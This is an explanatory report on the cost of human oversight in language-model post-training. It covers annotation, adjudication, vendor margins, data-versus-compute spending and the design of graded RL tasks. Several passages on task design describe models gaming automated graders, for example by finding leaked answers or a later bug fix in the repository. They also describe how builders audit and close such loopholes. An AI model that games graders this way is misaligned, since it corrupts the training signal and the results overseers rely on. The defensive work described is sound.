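# Finding the bottleneck in the cost of human oversight during model training

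## Where people enter model training, and what counts as a bottleneck

Human oversight in training is the human work that produces or checks the signal an AI model learns from. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text from a huge body of existing writing, a stage called pretraining. By the end of it, the model has absorbed a lot of information but answers questions badly, because it may continue a question with whatever tended to follow similar sentences on the web. Developers then teach it to follow instructions in a stage called post-training, which involves most of the human judgment. People write sample answers, choose between answers, and build tasks that a computer can grade. This work takes money and time, so a developer who wants a better model from the same budget needs to know which part of it limits the rest.

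### Three ways human judgment reaches a model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three methods, and people do different work for each.

In supervised fine-tuning, someone writes a prompt (the request) and a good answer to it, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Early post-training relied heavily on these hand-written answers. According to Lambert, people who write for post-training now mostly supply prompts, which determine which topics the model practises on, or hard tasks at the limit of what models can do.

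Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces two or more answers to one prompt, and an annotator, meaning a person who labels such material, picks the better one. Thousands of these choices train a reward model, a separate model whose job is to score answers in the annotators' place. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

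1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training the reward model adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The annotators' judgment therefore reaches the language model indirectly, through scores on answers that no person reads. Some methods don't use a reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) names Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

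Developers collect comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But a comparison gives only relative information. As Lambert points out, the annotator picks one answer even if both are wrong.

Reinforcement learning can also run on tasks with graders, which are automatic checks that score the model's attempts. A grader can be a unit test for code, for example, or another model that applies a rubric (a written list of criteria). Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that build these tasks. In one typical task, the model has to fix a bug in a code repository, and the grader runs the tests to see whether they pass. In another, the model has to make a pivot table in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

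The people who build such a task write the prompt, the grader and often the simulated software around them. They then look for ways a model could cheat, such as finding the bug fix in a later version of the repository. The interviewees said it takes many rounds to close such loopholes. The builders also have to get the difficulty right. The training algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the builders can ask another person to do a "blind solve", working through the task without seeing the solution, to show that it is possible.

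With an automated grader, people make nearly all their judgments before the model's first attempt, and the grader then marks every attempt without them. A mistake in the grader recurs on every attempt at that task, whereas an annotator's mistake spoils only one comparison.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF in production is rarely a single pass, because developers keep revising the preference data, prompts, safety policies and reward models. Developers also replace some human feedback with AI feedback, which is judgment from a model. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the current balance between human and AI feedback.

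### One comparison, five stages

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is short, clear and reassuring. Answer B is clumsier, but warns that the combination can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. This pair is one item, a unit of work that must now go through the pipeline.

People do part of the work before a pair of answers exists. In **task design**, they decide which prompts to use, what annotators should judge and by what rules, such as whether a missing warning outweighs clear prose and whether annotators may call a tie. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice, and notes that the developers who used the eight-point scale reduced the ratings to A or B before training the reward model. A design can also split the judgment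 into steps. On the annotation platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each answer alone for factual grounding, safety and format, with reference notes beside it, and then compare the answers side by side.

**Labeling** is the first judgment on the item. Three annotators read the ibuprofen pair. Two like the clear answer and pick A, while the third notices the warning and picks B.

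In **expert adjudication**, a more qualified person checks a label or decides a case that the annotators could not. On this project, the annotators split over a medical question, so it goes to a pharmacist, who picks B.

**Disagreement resolution** is the rule that turns the pair's conflicting judgments into a training signal, and the model may learn opposite lessons from the same human work depending on which rule is used. A majority vote among the annotators trains the reward model to prefer A, but if the pharmacist overrules them, it is trained to prefer B. Averaging the judgments gives a weak preference or none. A developer could also keep every judgment and train on their distribution.

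**Review latency** is the time from when the model produces the two answers to when a usable judgment on them reaches training. It covers the whole process, including both the minutes people spend on the item and the time it waits for an annotator's shift, for the pharmacist, or for a vendor's next weekly delivery. A judgment that takes twenty minutes of human attention can easily take three weeks to arrive. By then the developer may be training a newer version of the model that writes different answers. Judgments on outputs of the current model or a recent version of it are called on-policy data. Lambert lists the need for such data as one of the two main difficulties of preference data, along with the cost and complexity of collecting it.

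The same stages apply to the other two routes, but human effort is divided differently among them. For a coding task with unit tests, most of the human effort goes into design. The grader labels each attempt quickly, and a blind solve serves as the expert check. But a task becomes less useful as the model improves, and one interviewee in Barber and Denain suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

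### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People in the industry use "bottleneck" loosely. Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck for scaling AI capabilities, but later say the core operational bottleneck is keeping quality up while producing more. One founder told them that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and controlling quality is. Within one article, the bottleneck is thus the supply of an input, a trade-off between quality and quantity, or a management job, so a reader deciding where to spend money could come away with several answers.

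Any of the five stages can be a bottleneck in three senses. It can cost the most, it can set the lowest limit on label quality, which more care at other stages can't raise, or it can be the slowest. These can be different stages, as a hypothetical example shows.

A team buys 10,000 comparisons of medical answers like the ibuprofen pair for $200,000. Three annotators label each comparison at $4 a judgment. One pharmacist reviews the 1,500 comparisons on which they disagree, at $40 each and 50 a day. The guideline doesn't cover missing warnings, so on a tenth of the comparisons all three annotators choose the reassuring answer when the team would have wanted the cautious one. The pharmacist never sees these errors because only disagreements are sent for review.

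| Stage | Cost | Working days | Correct labels if every other stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task design | $12,000 | 10 | **90%** |
| Labeling | **$120,000** | 5 | 97% |
| Expert adjudication | $60,000 | **30** | 99% |
| Disagreement resolution | $8,000 | 1 | 98% |

Labeling is the bottleneck in spending because it costs the most. For the training team, which waits nine weeks for its data, the bottleneck is the pharmacist. Quality is limited by the guideline, which took 6% of the budget. The table has no row for review latency because that is the total of the days in the third column, plus any waiting between steps.

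### The binding stage

To decide what to do next, the team has to go beyond these three meanings and ask how much one more dollar or hour at each stage would improve the finished model. The binding stage is the one where that improvement is largest. It has the largest ΔQ/Δx_s, where Q is the quality of the finished model and x_s is the money or time spent at stage s.

If the invented team had another $10,000, it could label about 830 more items, but a tenth of them would be wrong in the same way as before, which would slightly reinforce the reward model's mistake. If the team instead spent the money on a trial run and a rewritten guideline, it might settle half of the missing-warning cases, which would correct 500 labels. It could also find and train a second pharmacist, which would cut the pharmacist step from 30 days to 15.

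The best place to spend money depends on the deadline. Without one, the guideline is the bottleneck. If the training run starts in seven weeks and can only use a finished dataset, the bottleneck is the pharmacist, because the current process takes 46 working days and even a perfect dataset would not help if it missed the run. Labeling costs the most, but it is the wrong place to spend the money in either case.

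Under this definition, the binding stage can change. Once the guideline is good, the next $10,000 probably belongs elsewhere. The binding stage can also be different for money than for time. Stages affect each other's value too, since each label is worth more under a better guideline. Barber and Denain make a related point that a cheap, badly built graded task may waste the computing power used to train on it. The loss then falls on the computing budget rather than the task budget. The most important consequence for readers of published figures is that a cost breakdown can't identify the binding stage, because it gives totals and averages rather than the effect of adding money or time to a stage. Finding the binding stage takes an experiment, or at least a record of what happened when somebody changed one stage and left the others alone.

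### What the public record leaves out

Such records hardly exist for the leading laboratories. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 disclosure items. Three items cover where human-made training data comes from, what instructions the people who made it received, and how the company pays and protects them. Companies scored an average of 31% on the data acquisition group, which includes these three items. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which assesses the o3 model, lists all three as "Not disclosed". Meta had published its instructions for creating data in an earlier year but stopped. Only IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues what their models cost to build, and even IBM's breakdown, which puts $2 million of $10 million toward post-training and its experiments, does not separate spending on people from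 spending on computing.

Seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 14 a year earlier. The average score also fell, from 58 to about 41, although part of that drop reflects stricter questions and a different set of companies.

Disclosure laws have added little information so far. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings under California's training-data law as broad and general. The European Union also requires a public summary of training data. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), the section on data made by the company and its vendors is two sentences long. One mentions work with experienced professionals, but the section gives no costs, volumes or stages. Anthropic's notice on model training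 lists the criteria its human reviewers apply, including quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but gives little detail about how the reviewing works. In Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all begin on the same page.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent preference datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

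A laboratory with a low disclosure score may still measure these things, and the large ones very likely know their own costs in detail. But outsiders have to rely on interviews and on academic datasets and benchmarks, whose makers do publish pay rates, agreement figures and rejection counts. Both sources have known biases. Several of the people who told Barber and Denain that good tasks are scarce sell tasks for a living. Academic projects are usually smaller and run once, and often no training run depends on the result. They are therefore a fair guide to what a label costs and how often people agree, but they reveal little about what delay costs a laboratory in the middle of a training run.

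## Measuring what each stage costs

To find the bottleneck, a team has to know how many more accepted items another $10,000 would buy at each stage. An accepted item is one that passed every check and went into training. Teams more often quote the price per label because that number is on the invoice, but it can be several times lower than the cost per accepted item.

### The ledger for one accepted item

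A project pays some costs once and others again for every item it starts:

**cost per accepted item = F / N + (k × p + a × e) / y**

F is the fixed cost of writing and piloting guidelines, building the labeling interface, and recruiting and training annotators. N is the number of accepted items. Each item the team starts gets k labels at a price of p each, and a share a of the items goes to an expert, who charges e per item. The yield, y, is accepted items divided by items started. Dividing by y spreads the cost of failed items over the accepted ones, so at a yield of 50%, the cost of each accepted item includes the cost of two started items.

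A hypothetical project needs 2,000 accepted items and has a yield of 80%, so it has to start 2,500. Guidelines and training cost $30,000. Three annotators label each item at $10 a label, and an expert adjudicates 25% of the items at $60 each.

| Line | Calculation | Total | Per accepted item | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | | $30,000 | $15.00 | 21% |
| Labeling | 2,500 × 3 × $10 | $75,000 | $37.50 | 53% |
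| Expert adjudication | 2,500 × 25% × $60 | $37,500 | $18.75 | 26% |
| Total | | $142,500 | $71.25 | 100% |

Each item costs $71.25, although a single label costs $10. Part of the gap comes from the 500 rejected items, which cost $22,500 in labels and adjudication and which no invoice lists separately. Because rejected items add to the cost, a rival vendor charging $8 per label would cost this team more if its work pulled the yield below about 69%.

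The formula assumes that every rejected item costs the full price, which is right if items fail at the last check but too high if a screening step removes them before anyone labels them. A team that loses items at several points should record the yield at each one. There is no separate term for resolving disagreements, because a voting rule costs almost nothing to run and k already includes the extra labels it needs. The formula also leaves out waiting time, so a project can look cheap and still deliver too late.

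Onboarding also grows with the number of annotators, so F isn't entirely fixed. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators who first did an exercise that drew out their own experience of the subject spent a median of 18.6 minutes on things other than labeling, against 7.9 minutes for the rest. They labeled slightly faster afterwards, and *Activating the Annotator* projects that the exercise would make up for the time it takes after roughly 48 items per annotator. The paper calls this projection illustrative, and the difference in speed was not statistically significant. Whether or not labeling speeds up, a project that spreads the same items over twice as many people incurs the overhead twice as often.

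### How volume changes the shares

If the invented project needs a different number of items but its prices, yield and fixed costs stay the same, the cost breakdown is quite different.

| Accepted items | Cost per accepted item | Fixed costs | Labeling | Expert adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $116.25 | 52% | 32% | 16% |
| 2,000 | $71.25 | 21% | 53% | 26% |
| 10,000 | $59.25 | 5% | 63% | 32% |

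Below about 530 items, the guidelines and training cost more than all the labeling and adjudication together. At 10,000 items they account for only $3 of the $59 cost per item, but a mistake in the guidelines spoils twenty times as many items as it would at 500. Extra care may therefore be cheapest at this stage, which has the smallest share of the budget, since doubling the fixed budget would add only another $3 per item.

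This matters for anyone reading published figures, since most of them come from small academic projects. *OpenCUA* (2025) is a rare public record of what training data costs at higher volume. The project recorded people doing tasks on a computer, to train models that operate one. Collecting 22,000 tasks took six months and about $20,000 in annotation, at around ten tasks an hour. A model then wrote out the reasoning behind each recording for another $0.60 per task on average. The whole dataset cost about $32,000, or $1.45 per task, of which about 91 cents went to human annotation. Those two expenses account for the entire total, so it leaves out guidelines, training and the researchers' own time. An unrecorded $10,000 of design work would add only 45 cents per task across 22,000 tasks, but $20 per item in a dataset of 500.

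### What published ledgers contain

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of what each stage cost. Its Cognitive Atrophy benchmark tests whether models that offer mental-health support do the user's thinking for them. Calibrating the experts and writing the coding manual took 40 hours and $2,500. Onboarding the reviewers, who were clinical trainees, took 15 hours and $1,500. The main annotation of 4,100 model responses took 163 hours and $6,528. The total was $2.57 per response, and the first two stages, which are fixed costs, made up 38% of it.

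The team trained seven reviewers but excluded one on quality grounds, so some of those fixed costs produced nothing usable. The ledger also lists no adjudication costs. The reviewers made 4,924 judgments on 4,100 responses, so at least about 80% of the responses had only one reviewer. A project can avoid adjudication costs by not collecting the second labels that would reveal disagreements. Badawi and colleagues partly made up for this by testing the reviewers against the experts' answers on a shared set beforehand.

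They conclude that reliable human evaluation, rather than running the models, is the main bottleneck in benchmarks of this kind. Their evidence is a bill, so the conclusion applies to spending.

Other projects leave out the fixed costs but separate the first judgment from the check. *MRMR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for search systems that handle both text and images. Annotators took ten minutes on average per question, and validators took four to check it. At the base rate of $7 an hour, that is about $1.63 per question. Three of the eight validators also co-wrote the paper, and their hours may not appear on any payroll.

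The price per question also doesn't reflect the low yield of usable documents. A GPT model and a human expert each judged whether a web document helped to answer the question, and the team discarded the ambiguous cases, which were 30 to 60% of documents depending on the field. Each usable document therefore took 1.4 to 2.5 times as much work as judging a single document.

Checking cost relatively more in *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal chatbots. Sixteen students drafted 800 requests for legal advice, for $560 in all. Two experts with master's degrees in law then each spent 15 hours reviewing all 800 at $15 an hour, for a total of $450. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking took an even larger share of the cost of TRAIL, an older dataset in which people marked the errors in records of AI agents at work. By its estimate, each record took 35 minutes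 to label and then went through four 20-minute checks, for a total of about $38 at an assumed $20 an hour.

*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative budget, with every assumption stated, for labelling how news articles portray people and organisations. It is not a record of actual spending. Setup costs €5,200. This covers an expert, at €100 an hour, spending 40 hours on guidelines and a pilot and eight on supervision, plus 16 hours of annotator training at €25 an hour. To produce 10,000 labels, annotators read 7,000 articles at 2.5 minutes each and then spend a minute on each label, while an expert spends two minutes reviewing each label in a 10% sample. Production and review cost €14,791.67, bringing the total to €19,991.67, or just under €2 per label.

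| Ledger | Human work per item | Fixed costs | Labeling or drafting | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badawi and colleagues: model responses | $2.57 | 38% | 62% | none listed |
| Zhang and colleagues: search questions | $1.63 | left out | 71% | 29% |
| *LexPilot*: requests for legal advice | $1.26 | left out | 55% | 45% |
| Ma and colleagues: TRAIL records | $38 | left out | 30% | 70% |
| Chatterjee and colleagues: sentiment labels (scenario) | €2.00 | 26% | 57% | 17% |

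Checking accounts for 17 to 70% of the cost in ledgers that list it, mostly because teams chose to check different amounts. The scenario sends a tenth of its labels to an expert, while *LexPilot* had two experts look at everything and TRAIL checked each record four times. The percentages therefore don't measure an inherent cost of the stage.

Wages affect the totals just as much. An *MRMR* question takes 14 minutes of work and costs $1.63. At the $40 an hour that Badawi and colleagues paid their reviewers, it would cost $9.33. If a team records minutes as well as dollars, other teams can recalculate the cost using their own wages.

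The scenario also shows how a per-label rate can mislead even when everyone agrees on wages. Its production cost splits into about €7,300 for reading the articles, €4,200 for labeling and €3,300 for expert review. Reading is the largest cost, and it depends on how many labels an annotator can give per article. Chatterjee and colleagues use one dataset with 1.13 labels per article and another with 17.27. At the scenario's rates, the reading for 10,000 labels would cost about €9,200 in the first and €600 in the second, although the gap would be narrower if the second dataset's articles were longer.

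Rare cases add a search cost. Suppose the team needs 1,000 examples of a kind that makes up 1% of the articles. Annotators have to look through about 100,000 candidates, and at half a minute each this costs €20,833, more than everything else in the scenario combined. If the kind makes up 7.5% of the articles, the search costs €2,778. The missing safety warnings in the earlier medical example could be a rare case, and a team that wanted more of them would need to budget for finding them as well as labeling them.

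### What a vendor's price contains

These ledgers all come from academic work, where researchers often recruit annotators themselves or hire a small service. The leading laboratories buy much of their human data from large vendors, and part of what they pay does not go to annotators.

Mercor offers the best view of this split. The company organises professionals such as lawyers and doctors to write and judge training data. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026. The Information saw financial documents showing gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Gross revenue here is everything customers pay, including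 the contractors' share.

That share is about two-thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030.

If the invented project bought its $75,000 of labels on mid-2026 terms, about $50,000 would reach the annotators. The other $25,000 would cover the vendor's own staff, recruiting and software, as well as its profit. Barber and Denain found that buyers pay vendors partly for quality checks and supervision, and partly because a vendor can staff a large project faster than a laboratory could hire. Some of this would count as fixed cost in the formula above. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that training and supervision shouldn't be folded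 into a per-label rate. A vendor's price does fold them in, so a buyer who wants to know what each stage costs has to ask the vendor for the split.

The forecast margins would make prices even harder to interpret. At a 56% margin, a customer would pay about 50% more than in mid-2026 for the same work, with workers' pay unchanged. Mercor expects its margin to rise because of scale and a changing mix of business, so its customers may never see such a price increase. But higher spending on human data would not by itself be evidence that models were getting more human attention.

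### Human data against compute

Vendor revenue is also the basis for the best-known claim about total spending. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated 2024 revenue of major data-labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The total was about 3.1 times higher than the computing cost of training top models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. They predict that human data will be the bottleneck for AI progress if the trends continue.

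Barber and Denain appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated software around graded tasks. OpenAI's 2026 computing budget for research and development was projected at around $19 billion. Even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size, they write, compute spending "will still dwarf" spending on environments.

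The two comparisons measure different things on both sides.

| | Zhu and Kang | Barber and Denain |
|---|---|---|
| Human side | Revenue of major labeling companies in 2024, from all customers | Spending on training environments that one laboratory discussed |
| Compute side | Final training runs of top models released in 2024 | All research and development compute at another laboratory in 2026 |
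| Result | Human data costs 3.1 times as much as compute | Environments cost about a twentieth as much as compute |

Zhu and Kang use a broad measure of human costs, vendor revenue, which includes the vendors' margins and can include data for models that nobody released, though it misses the laboratories' own staff. Their measure of compute costs is narrow and leaves out the research before a final run and the cost of building data centers. Barber and Denain leave preference labels and written answers out of their human costs but include every experiment in their compute costs. The two results can both be correct because they count different costs.

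Zhu and Kang support their total with two smaller cases, both weaker than they appear. The final training of the model MiniMax-M1 cost about $500,000 in compute and used about 140,000 examples. MiniMax did not publish a labeling cost, so Zhu and Kang assume $100 per example, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the compute. They point out that the data would still cost more than the compute if their estimate were ten times too high. But the two costs are equal at $3.57 per example, and several of the academic ledgers above show lower figures. The examples would have cost about $200,000 at *OpenCUA*'s $1.45 each, and nearly $10 million at the invented project's $71.25. The result therefore depends almost entirely on what sort of person made the examples, or whether a person made them at all. The other case is stronger. SkyRL-SQL, a model for writing database queries, used $360 of compute and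 600 annotations, so the human work costs more than the compute if each annotation costs over 60 cents. But this is better evidence of how cheap it is to adjust an existing small model than of costs at the frontier.

Their growth figure is not a reliable measure of the market's growth. They report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, and they note that Mercor largely drives the result. But Mercor had only $10 million in gross revenue in 2024, according to Hornstein in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, while Scale AI took in about $870 million. Weinberg, in *Scale AI’s Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half*, reported half-year sales of almost $400 million for Scale, which fits 2024. If those sales had nearly quadrupled, Scale sold about $100 million in the first half of 2023, and a market that included it would have needed at least $8.8 billion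 of sales in 2024 to grow 88-fold. The growth figure shouldn't be extrapolated, but the 3.1 ratio doesn't depend on it.

Estimates of one vendor's revenue for a single year can differ by a factor of three, depending on how revenue is defined. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Mercor at $34.6 million for the end of 2024, using an annualized rate, which scales up the latest month or so to a full year. For a company growing this fast, that rate is far higher than the money it has actually taken in. By the same measure, Sacra estimates that Mercor reached $3 billion at the end of October 2026. That figure covers all of Mercor's customers and equals about a sixth of what OpenAI alone was due to spend on research and development compute that year. A proper total would have to include other vendors and laboratories, but compute probably still costs more when both sides are counted broadly.

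A team deciding between better data and more compute needs to compare their costs on the same task. Barber and Denain cite such a comparison from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends around $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning, while the task itself is usually priced at $200 to $2,000.

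## Task design: instructions, rubrics and graders

When a laboratory pays $200 to $2,000 for a training task, it is mostly paying for design work, which includes deciding what the model should do, writing the instructions and building a way to tell good work from bad. Writing guidelines for an annotation project is similar work. Every later stage depends on these choices, because annotators and graders apply whatever rules the designers gave them.

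### Writing instructions for annotators

A team that collects human judgments can design the task in six steps.

1. **Define the behavior.** Write down what the finished model should do, in terms that two people could check. "Be helpful about medicines" is too vague, but an annotator can look for "mentions any risk that would change what a careful patient does".
2. **Write rules and edge cases.** The rules have to settle conflicts between good qualities, such as a clear answer that leaves out a warning.
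3. **Pilot.** Several annotators label the same small set of items, and the designers label it separately.
4. **Measure the confusion.** Count the disagreements under each rule and for each type of item, because one average over the whole set hides where they are.
5. **Revise.** Rewrite the rules that caused trouble and try them on fresh items, since annotators may remember the old ones.
6. **Freeze.** Give the guidelines a version number and stop changing them. If a later change is unavoidable, relabel the items it affects, or the model will train on two sets of rules.

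In the fourth step, disagreement among the annotators usually means a rule is unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the designers, a rule is probably missing. A team that only measures agreement between annotators won't notice the missing rule. In the earlier medical example, all three annotators wrongly chose the reassuring answer on a tenth of the comparisons.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a good example of this procedure. OpenAI wanted software developers to look for faulty tasks in a coding benchmark, so its engineers first carefully labeled 50 tasks themselves. They used these tasks to test candidates, gave each candidate detailed feedback, and published the rubric. Annotators rated each kind of fault from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more meant the task should be removed.

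Fifty items are enough to expose common problems but not rare ones. If a type of item makes up a share q of the data, the chance that n random items include at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 50 items, the chance is over 99% for a type that makes up a tenth of the data, but only 39% for one that makes up a hundredth. A team would need about 300 random items for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer type. It is usually cheaper for the designers to search for difficult cases, or invent them, and add them to the pilot.

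### Checking a task that has a grader

Annotators can report a rule that makes no sense, but an automated grader will apply it anyway. A graded task therefore needs four more checks before anyone trains a model on it.

| Check | What the builders do | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Run a known correct solution through the grader | A grader that fails the known solution | A grader that fails other correct solutions |
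| Independent solve | Ask someone to do the task from the prompt alone | Missing information, impossible tasks | Shortcuts |
| Attempts to game the grader | Look for ways to score without doing the work | Leaked answers, lenient tests | Tests that are too strict |
| Difficulty check | Run the model on the task many times | Tasks that are too easy or too hard | Whether a "hard" task is just broken |

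Software can do the reference check cheaply. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a project called SWE-rebench that started with 450,000 code changes from GitHub and kept 21,336 as tasks, or just under 5%. Each task needed at least one test that failed before the developers' own fix, and the fix had to make every failing test pass without breaking any others. This check confirms that one correct solution passes, but not whether a different correct solution would.

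Running a trivial program on a set of tasks is an easy way to test whether they can be gamed. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a set of tasks in which a model diagnoses broken training jobs. In an early version, information attached to the prompts gave away the answers, and a simple keyword-matching rule got a perfect score of 1.000. After the builders fixed the leak, the same rule scored 0.296. A mid-tier model scored 0.676, within their target range of 0.60 to 0.75.

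Fixing a lenient grader can make it too strict, since a new test meant to block a cheat may also fail honest work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) guards against this by running each new test on the reference solution first, and also runs it on the cheat it is supposed to block.

### Why a task needs both successes and failures

The difficulty check matters because of how reinforcement learning uses the scores. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model attempts the same task many times and each attempt gets an "advantage":

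**advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores**

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts and two succeed. Each success gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18, so training pushes the model strongly toward whatever it did in the two successes. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the laboratory pays to compute attempts from which the model learns nothing.

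If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n attempts include both a success and a failure is

**1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n**

If a model passes a task 2% of the time, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. This fits the minimum pass rate of 2 or 3% that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. With fewer attempts, the minimum has to be higher, since a group of 16 attempts at a 2% pass rate has only a 28% chance of containing both.

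One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30%, because some tasks the model always fails become learnable as it improves. The reason for discarding a task with a pass rate of around 70% is that the computing is probably better spent on something harder. The model can still learn from that task, because a group of 64 attempts is almost certain to include both passes and failures.

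### What laboratories pay for tasks

Barber and Denain's survey from early 2026 is the fullest public account of what this work costs. They interviewed 18 people, nine in calls and nine in writing.

| What the laboratory buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
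| A quarter's contract with a vendor | Often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Only one person gave the $300,000 figure, whereas several agreed on the price of a task. The website figure comes from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, where Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such replicas. A laboratory can reuse a replica for later models, and one replica may support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, a $300,000 replica adds $1,000 to the cost of each, so the simulated software can easily cost as much per task as the task itself.

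Interviewees consistently named resistance to gaming as the most important sign of quality, even though models had become less likely to game graders over the previous year. The hard part of producing more tasks is management and quality control, which means coordinating a growing number of task builders, keeping them motivated, and making sure they don't hand the work to a language model. One lab researcher complained that everyone "vibe codes" buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

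Several interviewees sell tasks, but they gain little by admitting that they struggle with quality, and one founder said this difficulty was what limited the company's revenue. The claims about quality control are therefore more believable than those about scarcity. The prices may already be out of date, since Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year.

Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task was a forecast by a company that sells such tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculated it as follows:

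**500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per training run**

**$480 × 5 runs = $2,400**

A token is a short piece of text. The public price for xAI's model Grok 4 was $15 per million tokens written, though a laboratory's own cost may be lower. The figure of 500,000 tokens assumed that attempts would become five times longer within a year. At about 100,000 tokens, the length Erdil and colleagues were seeing in August 2025, the same calculation gives $480 for all five runs.

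They argue that a laboratory spending thousands on computing for each task would be foolish to buy $100 tasks, and they predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each one. Most prices in the survey about half a year later were lower than that. The calculation still supports the more modest claim that a laboratory could afford a fairly thorough check of every task it buys, and this doesn't depend on the exact figure. If 30% of tasks were broken and training on them achieved nothing, the average loss per task would be $144 at the lower computing cost and $720 at the higher one.

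### How many designs fail review

Projects that check their task designs carefully discard many of them. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 long office tasks that run across 23 business applications. A language model drafted the tasks. Human experts then checked each draft for ambiguous wording, impossible steps and contrived work, and accepted it, rejected it or sent it back. Many drafts went through two or three rounds, and only 45% of candidates survived. During review, the experts also did each task by hand and looked for anything the grading script checked that was missing from the instructions.

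Tasks designed by experts can fail too. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) asked physicists to turn their own research projects into tasks and accepted 56 of 182 submissions (31%). Contributors had to run leading AI agents on each task at least three times. A reviewer from a related field then read the records of those runs, looking for correct work that failed and wrong work that passed. Common faults included ambiguous instructions and numerical tolerances so tight that an agent with the right physics still failed. Reviewers also rejected submissions that looked entirely AI-generated, so design faults don't account for all of the 69% that were not accepted.

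If every draft cost the same, an accepted task would cost 2.2 times as much as a draft at *SaaS-Bench*'s acceptance rate and 3.3 times as much at *FrontierPhysics*'s. A designer who budgeted for only as many drafts as the final set has tasks would run out of money before half of them were accepted.

Three audits by OpenAI show that faults also persist in widely used tasks. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Its graders are the tests that the projects' developers wrote for their own fixes, and the model can't see them.

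| Benchmark | Tasks that engineers reviewed | Engineers per task | Faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1,699, chosen at random | 3 | 68.3% of those reviewed |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model struggled | At least 6 | 59.4% of those reviewed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by an automatic filter | 5 | 34.1% of all 731 |

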